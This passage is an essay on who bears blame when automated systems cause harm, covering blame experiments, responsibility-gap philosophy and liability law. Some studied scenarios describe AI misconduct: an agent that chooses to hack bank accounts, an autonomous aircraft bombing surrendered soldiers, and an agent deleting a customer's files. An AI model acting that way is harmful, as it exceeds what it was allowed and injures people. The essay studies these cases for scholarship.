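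A small change in the definition of responsibility can leave nobody responsible. In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, enough for either to do the damage alone. A factory counts as responsible only if it could have guaranteed that there would be no damage, whatever the other did. If they decide at the same time, neither could have guaranteed this, so if factory A dumps its waste and factory B does not, nobody is responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formula, by contrast, would give A a score of 1. The order of decisions also matters, because *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) takes earlier decisions as given. If A keeps its waste and B then dumps, B is responsible because only its choice was left.

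### Duties and the decision to rely

None of these formulas takes duties into account. Suppose a supervisor and a visitor are standing next to a factory's emergency stop button, both see a robot arm moving towards a worker, and neither presses it. Either could have prevented the injury, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and if both knew what the button did, they have the same degree of blame. The visitor may have behaved badly, but watching the robot was the supervisor's job. An analyst who wants the score to reflect that must first decide who had which duties, and most of the disagreement is likely to be about those duties.

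A low score is not always an excuse either. Imagine two doctors who approve every recommendation from software that reads X-rays. One has compared the software's record with her own and found that it makes fewer mistakes, even on the scans she feels sure about. The other approves the recommendations without reading them so that he can go home early. By Douer and Meyer's formula, both have a share of 0. The first doctor is doing what the students with the hard task should have done. The second never found out whether he should trust the software. If it misses a tumour that he would have caught by looking at the scan, his failure to look has a degree of responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's formula.

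## Do people's judgements of blame follow actual control?

Most people who hear about a crash decide who is to blame without calculating anyone's degree of responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish thinks they too often blame the nearest human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame while the technology looks faultless.

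Elish claims that people blame the operator more than others who had as much control or more, which experiments can test. Elish also thinks that operators with limited control don't deserve so much blame. That is a claim about how people ought to assign blame, so no survey can settle it.

### Flight 447

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those measurements, so the aircraft handed control to the pilots and dropped the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the junior pilots raised the nose instead of lowering it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. At the steepest angles, the computer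 treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

French investigators listed the crew's responses, poor feedback from the aircraft and insufficient training among the causes. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up on this model and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

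This interpretation of news coverage is open to challenge. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, so they may have deserved some of the blame. A few chosen accidents can't show how common the pattern is, and Elish gives one that doesn't fit it. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The machine's operators couldn't have known about the malfunction unless patients reported pain, and the story came out only after months of investigation.

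*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot and who is blamed for missing a harmful recommendation. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad and Levine (2020), with six colleagues, ran five experiments in the United States using invented crashes that killed pedestrians. In the most relevant versions, the car had a main driver and a second driver who was meant to watch the first and correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. A machine driving under human supervision resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and a person driving with a machine ready to intervene resembles Toyota's Guardian system. In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, and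 the researchers combined the two ratings.

In some cases only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian when the main driver had been on a safe course. Participants then blamed whichever driver had swerved, whether human or machine. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, gives the averages for the first experiment, which had 786 participants. In the shared cars, a machine that swerved scored 84 and a human who swerved scored 87, while the main driver, who had made no mistake, scored below 20.

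In the other crashes both drivers failed. The main driver kept going towards the pedestrian and the second driver did not step in.

| Main driver | Second driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |

In these figures, a human who shares a car with a machine gets about as much blame as one who shares it with another human. The main difference is that the machine gets 11 to 15 points less blame than it would alongside another machine. Elish's metaphor, by contrast, suggests that the human absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the machine.

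The gap in blame between human and machine was also much smaller in the most representative sample. On a 100-point scale, it averaged 17 points in the first experiment and was 11 in the fourth, which presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article. The fifth experiment repeated the fourth with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, and the gap was only 2.6 points. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* is an accurate title, though many readers would expect a bigger difference. Awad and Levine warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers, but this sample only weakly supports that warning.

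Even passengers in fully automated cars, who could do nothing, received blame scores of about 30. The maker of an ordinary car received 36 when its human driver failed to swerve. These scores may be weak evidence that people assign blame without control, because some people may just be reluctant to give anyone a zero.

These experiments don't show how much people's judgements of blame depend on a supervisor's control. When a machine drives and a person supervises, every fatal mistake by the machine is also a failure by the person to correct it. A supervisor with twenty seconds to correct a mistake has much more control than one with two, but the researchers did not vary the time available.

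### Drivers with little chance to react

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked directly about the driver's ability. (This is Niek Beckers of Delft, not the Beckers whose formula for responsibility includes α.) They told each of 250 people with driving licences about one crash. A car had been driving itself successfully for a long time when it met an unfamiliar situation and prompted the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so and the car crashed. In one version Robyn had been paying full attention, and in the others Robyn had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

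Participants understood that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but this had no significant effect on how responsible they held Robyn. Each point of lost ability, on a 100-point scale, lowered Robyn's responsibility rating by an estimated 0.07 points, and the top of the 99% confidence interval was 0.23. Even at 0.23, a driver judged 50 points less able would lose less than 12 points of responsibility. In the researchers' model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points lower than Robyn's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower. Participants judged Robyn about as harshly for a wandering mind as for a deliberate distraction.

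Beckers and colleagues therefore agree with Awad and Levine that people blame the driver more than the car, but they found a far larger gap. One reason may be that Robyn was distracted in four of the five versions. Another may be that Beckers and colleagues asked how far each party was "responsible", a word they meant to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Robyn's job was to supervise the car, however hard that was, so participants thinking about roles could rate Robyn as highly responsible without blaming Robyn much.

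The distractions make the result harder to interpret because they may be the driver's fault. Reading the news makes Robyn less able to brake, which might reduce the blame, but it is also careless, which might increase it. If these effects cancel out, ability will seem not to matter. A cleaner test would keep Robyn attentive and vary only the time available to brake, for example two seconds or ten.

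Other research on cars has found the opposite. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite studies from 2021 and 2025 in which people blamed humans less than automated vehicles, and a 2025 healthcare study in which people blamed humans and automated systems similarly. So people do not always blame the nearest human, even for road crashes.

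### Software agents that break the law

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments, with British and American participants, about an AI agent that steals money by hacking bank accounts. They varied who made which decisions. The figures are average blame out of 100.

| What happens | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
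| A person tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose to hack, and who made that choice is a reasonable measure of control. The user in the second row was the nearest human but was blamed much less than the software. Unlike Robyn, this user had not taken on watching every step. Participants also judged a person who followed an order to hack (87) much more harshly than an AI that did the same (47). This may also reflect control, since people can usually refuse an order and participants may have doubted that the software could.

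Other results are harder to explain in this way. When the story added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants blamed the user less and the AI about as much as before, although this user had also left the agent unsupervised. Another version of the second story split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had given the same harmless instruction and had the same control as before. Chockler and Halpern's scores depend on which variables the analyst includes, and ordinary people's judgements seem to have a similar weakness.

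### Where the machine's blame goes in court

Participants in these experiments could blame the AI itself, but a court can't order it to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide fault when they can't blame the AI. They taught 199 American mock jurors a simplified legal test of fault. Each juror then considered two cases of harm involving generative AI and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the system in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

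Three jurors began with the same answer in a case about a leaked manuscript, but revised it differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company that deployed it, and the second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share. If a court reduced damages by the victim's share, the third juror's revision would cut the victim's compensation from 90% of the loss to 75%.

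The victim, the user or both received a noticeably larger share than before in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. But that count includes jurors like the second one, who kept the human parties' shares in proportion. The victim's or user's share rose more than proportionally in only 26 of 95 judgements (27%). This figure is better evidence of a crumple zone, but it may still be too high. Some jurors may just have changed their minds, and no group answered twice with the AI still on the list to check for this.

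### Feeling responsible after advice from an AI

People who work with an AI system also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject every action.

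People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with more. There was no significant difference between having two, four or six. Being allowed to reject the AI's only suggestion did not make people feel as responsible as having a choice between actions did. They rarely rejected the suggestion, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

These feelings depended on having a choice, whether or not the choice could help. In the last emergency, people with six buttons felt more responsible than people with one, even though every action led to a crash. Earlier crashes may also have influenced their ratings. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices". For example, a company could add a useless second button to make its supervisors feel responsible.

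### Knowing how it ended

Nearly everyone who judges an accident knows that it happened, and this can bias their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff first described in 1975, might lead them to think that the motorway driver should have expected the car to fail to detect the lorry. Outcome bias, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described in 1988, makes people think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even if they know what the odds were. They might accept that the risk was only 1 in 1,000 and still think the driver's decision to trust the car was worse because of the crash.

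*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains that negligence law requires jurors to avoid both biases. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth, Minnesota. In winter, ice or a loose boat could get stuck under the bridge and flood the riverbank. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under Learned Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Kamin and Rachlinski told the students this threshold.

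One group of students heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood. The others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In the first group, 24% (6 of 25) said the city should hire an operator, while 57% of the others (29 of 51) said it should have hired one. Because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 11 to 54 percentage points, but even 11 points would matter to a defendant.

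The judge warned about half of the students at the trial about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways the winter could have gone. This made almost no difference, as 56% of them held the city liable, compared with 58% of the rest. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may need to write down the alternatives, as participants did in some earlier studies where the bias shrank.

A witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, though never as high as the bridge. The verdict was probably easier to change because a student had to raise an estimate only slightly to cross the 10% line. If the risk had obviously been 1 in 10,000, hindsight might have changed the estimate without changing the verdict. The students asked to judge the risk before the flood could also have been the ones who were wrong, since people may underestimate disasters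 that haven't happened yet.

Learning from an outcome isn't always a bias. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for not systematically considering whether an outcome is evidence about the original risk or the quality of the decision. Suppose the city's experts had thought it equally likely that the annual risk was 2% or 14%. Their best estimate would have been 8%, too low to justify an operator. After a flood in the first winter, the 14% figure becomes seven times as likely as the 2% figure, and the best estimate rises to 12.5%. The city should then take the precaution, like the carmaker that learned from its first two deaths, but it was not negligent before the flood.

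After a car crash, hindsight can make both the driver and the manufacturer look worse than they deserve, so it doesn't by itself explain why people would blame the driver more.

### Would real jurors do the same?

Most of these participants read a short story, answered some questions and knew that nobody had died. Real jurors may hear days of evidence from both sides, receive legal instructions and argue with each other before they decide. Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment was the most like a trial, and Nguyen and colleagues trained their participants in the legal idea of fault, but in both experiments people decided alone. The Miami jury blamed a Tesla driver more than Tesla, which matches the results of the car experiments, but one verdict is weak support, particularly because that driver had been looking for his phone.

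The evidence also comes from few countries. The participants in the flood, mock-juror and shared-driving experiments were all in the United States, and those who judged the hacking agent were in the United States or Britain. Experience may also affect judgements of blame, and about 80% of the people who judged Robyn never or rarely drove a partially automated car.

### Is it a mistake to blame the driver?

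Many of Robyn's critics sensibly argued that Robyn had accepted the job of supervising the car by voluntarily buying or using it, and some mentioned the manual. This resembles the drunk-driving argument for tracing. It would let people blame a driver for relying on the car too much or opening a news article, even if the driver could do nothing at the end.

But drunk drivers generally know what alcohol does to them, whereas someone who buys a car with lane-centring may not know that supervising it tends to make people less alert. The manufacturer also made an earlier choice when it designed a car that needs constant supervision, and it was much better placed to know how people cope with that. If earlier choices justify blaming Robyn, they should also justify blaming the manufacturer, so they can't easily explain a gap of 56 points.

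Blaming a machine less when a human shares the driving is easier to defend than blaming a user less because a story describes one AI agent as two components, which looks like a plain mistake. A company that sells a car needing supervision has promised less than one that sells a car needing no driver, so the same failure to brake breaks a smaller promise.

Beckers and colleagues recommend telling the public how difficult it is to supervise a car, but they did not tell their own participants. In a new experiment, researchers could tell half the participants. If that half blamed Robyn less, the others had probably overestimated what a driver can do. If they blamed Robyn just as much, they may think that accepting the job of supervising the car matters more than being able to do it.

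## If nobody had enough control, is nobody responsible?

People sometimes blame a supervisor who could hardly have prevented a crash. Philosophers have also worried about the opposite case, in which a machine does serious harm and it would be unfair to blame anyone. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name. His argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
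2. Some machines keep changing their own rules while they are in use, so there is a growing class of machine actions that no manufacturer, programmer or operator can sufficiently predict or control.
3. Nobody is responsible for those actions.

The second step needs the most support. Matthias points out that an ordinary machine's manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns their house down with one is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. No manual can list what a machine will learn after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that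 the system has changed its own settings since installation, and that a system which learns by trial and error is bound to make errors.

In this account, programmers lose control gradually. They can read and correct the rules in an old-fashioned expert system. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so they mostly have to test it to see what it does. If it keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date.

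In Matthias's first case, a technician on Earth is steering a rover on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole in a sandstorm. The case involves no machine learning. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. He doesn't treat this as a crisis, so he needs to explain why it becomes one when the rover steers itself. His answer is largely that such cases will multiply as people come to depend on learning machines. That is a good reason to care about the problem, but it doesn't show that it is new.

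He also dismisses statistics too quickly. In a footnote he supposes we know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and objects that this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help us decide who is responsible. But Learned Hand's test for negligence needs only a probability, not a guarantee. A manufacturer who knows that 3 lifts in 100 fall short can find out how far short they fall and decide whether that is tolerable in an office or a hospital.

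### Sparrow's weapon

The best-known version of the argument is about war. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects them all.

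Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. If the system has also learned from experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The case for holding the commander responsible seems stronger, since officers who fire artillery accept the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that this comparison works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for its choices. Holding the machine responsible would require being able to punish it, and punishment requires suffering that people would take seriously. If we punished a machine and later found it innocent, we would have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong.

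Unlike Matthias, Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons. Having a person approve each strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects combat to become too fast for this.

A lot depends on what it means for a weapon to "really" choose, which Sparrow admits he leaves somewhat mysterious. He tries to make the idea more familiar by comparing these weapons with child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to answer for them. The comparison seems to count against him. Few people think that nobody is responsible when a militia sends ten-year-olds into a village with rifles. The adult who sent them is responsible, and the Rome Statute makes using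 children under fifteen to fight a war crime in its own right. If a commander can be responsible for handing a decision to a child who is unfit to make it, the same should be true of handing it to a machine. (Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, offered their "blank check" as another answer to Sparrow.)

### Which responsibility is missing?

Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. Later writers have separated them and found several responsibility gaps where he saw one.

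Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Culpability is deserving blame. Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to others, and public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a public forum that can question and judge them. Active responsibility concerns future outcomes, and a gap in it arises when the people who build or use a system don't realise what they ought to prevent, or lack the ability or motivation to prevent it.

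In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer to punish, and that robots will cause more and more harm. Robots can't deserve punishment, and their makers often won't either, because in his view only intention, recklessness or gross negligence would justify it. This can create another gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

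*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) begins with an engineering problem, the "semantic gap" between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. The paper attributes this gap to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. The same causes produce a gap in moral responsibility and a gap in liability, where nobody has to compensate the victim for the loss.

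One of their case studies is software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software sees only what is in the electronic records, which leave out some of the fluid that patients gain and lose. It could recommend more fluid for a patient whom a doctor at the bedside could see was already waterlogged. Suppose that a tired doctor follows this advice and the patient dies. Any of these gaps might then open up:

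| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A full statement of what the system should do | The designers meant "treat the patient well" but could specify only what the records contain |
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | The developer, hospital and doctor all took reasonable care |
| Retribution | Somebody who deserves the punishment that people want | The family wants a prosecution, and nobody was grossly negligent |
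| Liability | Somebody who must pay | The family can't prove a breach of duty, so it bears the loss |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can give reasons | The doctor can't tell the family why the software recommended fluid |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain the decision in public | A public hospital bought the software from a company that keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People ready to prevent the harm beforehand | The developer thought that checking for waterlogging was the doctor's job, and nobody trained the doctor to do it |

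Separating the gaps is useful because a measure that closes one can leave another open. An insurance fund would pay the family but wouldn't explain the recommendation. Better explanations might help the doctor talk to the family but wouldn't make anyone deserve blame. The last row is in tension with the second, because if the developer should have checked what doctors were trained to notice, then someone did fail to take reasonable care.

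Danaher's gap differs from the others because it depends on what people feel. The experiments on hacking agents support the psychological half of his argument, since participants readily blamed the software when it had chosen to hack. But a wish to punish can be misplaced, and Danaher doesn't claim that society must satisfy it. He observes that strict liability and insurance can fill a gap in compensation far more easily than this one. The danger is that people will find a scapegoat to punish.

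### Controlling the risk

Several philosophers reply that Matthias and Sparrow have overlooked control that people do have. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander can control a risk without controlling a particular strike. He counts a person as controlling an outcome if there is an order that they could give, such that

- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
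- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a drone attacks people who have surrendered on 1 patrol in 50. The commander who launches it doesn't control whether a particular patrol will include such an attack, because the same order usually leads to none. But the commander does control the risk, which is 2% with the order and zero without it. Over many patrols, the difference between controlling the risk and controlling the outcome shrinks. Someone who orders 100 patrols makes it about 87% likely that at least one will include an unlawful attack (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and should expect that to happen.

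This is a good answer to the claim that commanders have no control that matters. As Himmelreich says, it applies only if they could have kept the drone on the ground. It also leaves open how much responsibility they bear. He sets aside the knowledge condition and argues that control of the risk "partly" grounds responsibility, which might mean having to explain and perhaps apologise. If a 2% risk was unjustifiable, the commander is to blame for taking it. If the risk was one in a million and the alternative was shelling the area, the commander still owes the relatives an explanation but may not deserve blame. In the table's terms, Himmelreich's argument closes the gap in moral accountability but not always the gap in culpability.

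Sven Nyholm reaches a similar conclusion by treating people and machines as collaborators, with the people in charge. On this view, a self-driving car acts under the supervision and authority of people who set its goals and can change or stop it, so those people should be held responsible. This fits a drone squadron or a supervised car well. It fits Matthias's lift less well because nobody watches a lift, though the building's manager can still have it adjusted after the first complaint. As Himmelreich notes, Nyholm doesn't claim to offer a complete theory.

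### When everyone was careful

Another reply is that responsibility gaps are few and do little harm. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a vehicle that nobody can control or predict, without trying to reduce the danger, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is obviously responsible, however independent the vehicle was. So is anyone who uses such a machine recklessly or to hurt people. A gap can therefore exist only where everybody took proper care, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say exactly when a machine's independence excuses someone we would otherwise blame.

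This challenge is hard to meet. If the sepsis software's developer tested it thoroughly, published its limits and trained the doctors, and the software still harmed one patient in a way nobody could have foreseen, the case looks like a rare reaction to a well-tested drug. People regret deaths from such reactions without concluding that morality has broken down. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make the same point about bridges, which occasionally collapse even though nobody was at fault. They think a society may accept this if engineers have made failures as rare as technology allows and have limited both the total risk and the risk to each person.

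Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care. Engineers know from long experience what careful bridge-building involves, but nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for many AI systems. They are right about the uncertainty, but it need not excuse anyone. A company that can't say how much testing is enough has a reason to test more, or to wait. The uncertainty does make it harder for the company to know its duty and for a court to enforce it.

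Königs also sets aside the problem of many hands, where many small contributions together cause a harm. Responsibility gaps may be most likely in these cases. A single automated car can involve a driver, a carmaker, two software companies, data from thousands of other drivers, a standards agency and a licensing office. Each may reasonably rely on the others to catch a mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that learning machines created this problem, since large bureaucracies had it long before computers, but they think AI makes it worse by adding participants and making each one's contribution harder to trace.

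Daniel Tigard goes further than Königs and denies that there is any responsibility gap. In a 2021 article, he describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of technology. We can object to what a machine did, demand answers from the people around it and correct the machine, even if nobody is guilty. This is true, but Matthias could reply that correcting a machine is maintenance, and that he was asking about guilt.

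This debate rests on an older disagreement about whether people are responsible because of facts about them, such as how much control they had, or because it makes sense for others to respond to them with attitudes like resentment. A community can perhaps close a responsibility gap by changing its habits if the second view is right, but not if the first is. *Responsibility gaps and technology* frames the whole debate as a question about whether the facts or the attitudes come first, and concludes that the problem comes from how we think about responsibility, not from any advanced technology. That seems true of much of the argument between Matthias and Tigard, but it is less true of the sepsis case, in which the doctor can't explain the recommendation because of the technology and how the hospital bought it.

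Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), answers Königs by arguing that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is a fair point about the word "gap", which does suggest that something is missing that ought to be there. But Königs could accept it and call these cases blameless accidents instead. Both would still need to defend their views on whether such cases are harmful.

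### Too little control, or too little blame?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine or an organisation did, but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

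The argument's weakest premise is that having a reason to do something implies being able to do it. A bankrupt person who owes a friend $1,000 seems to have a reason to repay it, even without the money to do so. The argument also applies only to responsibility gaps that fit its definition. Danaher's claim that people want to blame somebody, for example, can be true whether or not blame is fitting.

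Their explanation of why people believe in gaps is more persuasive. Sometimes nobody is to blame, because the harm was an accident. Sometimes the blame is indirect, as it is for the drunk driver. With machines, the person indirectly to blame may be an engineer or a regulator hundreds of miles away, so it is easy to stop looking too soon. They also criticise arguments like Sparrow's, which rely on the fact that a human who did the same thing would face a war crimes charge. If the machine can't understand moral reasons, a better comparison is a young child, and we don't think there is a gap in responsibility just because we don't blame a toddler.

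They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine has less control than the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. In practice, the machine exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for something of its kind. The limit may be stricter for machines than for people, since we forgive some human weaknesses because nobody can design them out. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, had already proposed that designers, manufacturers and regulators bear whatever indirect blame there is. According to the later paper, these groups have a duty to close control gaps before anyone gets hurt.

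For the motorway crash, the question then becomes whether a car that fails to detect stationary lorries at 30 metres per second, and relies on a person to notice them, was too dangerous to sell. If it was, someone had a duty to improve it or to restrict where people could use it. This question is much more useful to a regulator than whether the driver or the software deserves the blame, and it connects the engineers' sense of control with the ethicists'. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the car was safe enough, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that the injured person was unlucky and that nobody is to blame, which is the conclusion that troubled Matthias.

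*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also calls the existing concept defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A distinction like this helps people choose a remedy. An investigation or better records may be enough when people don't know who is responsible, but when a machine is under the wrong sort of control, someone has to change the machine.

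### Would anyone want a gap?

In 2022, Danaher suggested that some responsibility gaps may be welcome in tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has to abandon one of them, and may feel guilty for years even after choosing as well as anyone could. If a machine made the choice, no individual would have to live with that guilt. Danaher recognises that handing over such choices has drawbacks, and doesn't recommend it for every difficult decision.

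Letting a machine choose between patients would relieve the doctor, but the responsibility gap might be smaller than it looks. Someone first has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient, the sicker one or whoever arrived first. Delegation therefore moves the tragic choice from a doctor under pressure to a committee with months to discuss it. That may be a good reason to delegate, but the committee then has to answer for its rule.

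Military writers worry more about people who want a responsibility gap for bad reasons. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute, warns that layers of computation and confidence scores can work as "a kind of moral car wash". Leaders may come to experience killing as something a procedure authorised rather than as their own act. The paper proposes reasserting the responsibilities of human command, which it calls inalienable.

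The car wash is a gap in active responsibility. The commander is still to blame for a reckless strike but no longer feels that it matters, and so takes less care over the next one. A doctor who delegates a tragic choice escapes guilt that was never deserved. It may be hard to design a system that offers this relief without also letting a commander escape deserved guilt by hiding behind a confidence score.

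### Liability without an answer about blame

Courts have to rule on liability even while philosophers disagree about responsibility. Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. For example, if a company's software agent deletes a customer's files while tidying a database, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously.

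AB 316 still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. They cannot argue that the machine caused the harm autonomously, but they can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is much closer to Matthias's argument. If the customer sues for negligence, they still have to prove that a reasonable company would have prevented the deletion.

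A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a simpler case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could claim its reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The policy on another page of the website did not allow this, and Air Canada refused his claim. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

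The decision doesn't bind other courts, but most of the philosophers discussed here would probably agree with it. The airline had put the chatbot on its website and could have checked its answers about fares, so it was clear without a theory of responsibility gaps that the airline should pay. The case shows that a defendant may claim there is a gap when there isn't one.

The Law Commission of England and Wales looked at harder cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a discussion paper of July 2025. It warns of "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system did. When a system acts independently, it can be hard to establish that anybody caused the harm in the legal sense. Many crimes require knowledge or intention, which the system's users may lack. If nobody can explain how the system reached its output, a claimant may be unable to prove that anyone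 was careless. The paper sets out these problems to encourage discussion and does not propose reforms.

Strict liability would close many of the gaps in compensation. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, compares it with the rule for wild animals, under which the keeper of an escaped tiger pays for any harm it does, however strong the cage was. Victims would no longer have to prove that anybody could have foreseen what a learning system did. The EU's new product rules are less strict than this, because the victim must still prove a defect. But Asaro worries that a large and uncertain liability would slow down useful inventions and favour big companies over hobbyists and open-source developers, who could never pay. It is also unclear which machines should be treated like wild animals, because a system that is safe at first may become dangerous as it runs,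 and its owner may not know how far it can change.

None of these rules settles the moral question. A company that wins because the claimant couldn't prove negligence may still have behaved badly. The family in the sepsis case could receive a large sum from an insurer without learning why the software recommended more fluid. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the expectation that new liability rules will solve the whole problem. A duty to keep records and explain the recommendation would help the family understand why the software made it, and a duty to train doctors might have saved the patient.

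### Machines as legal persons

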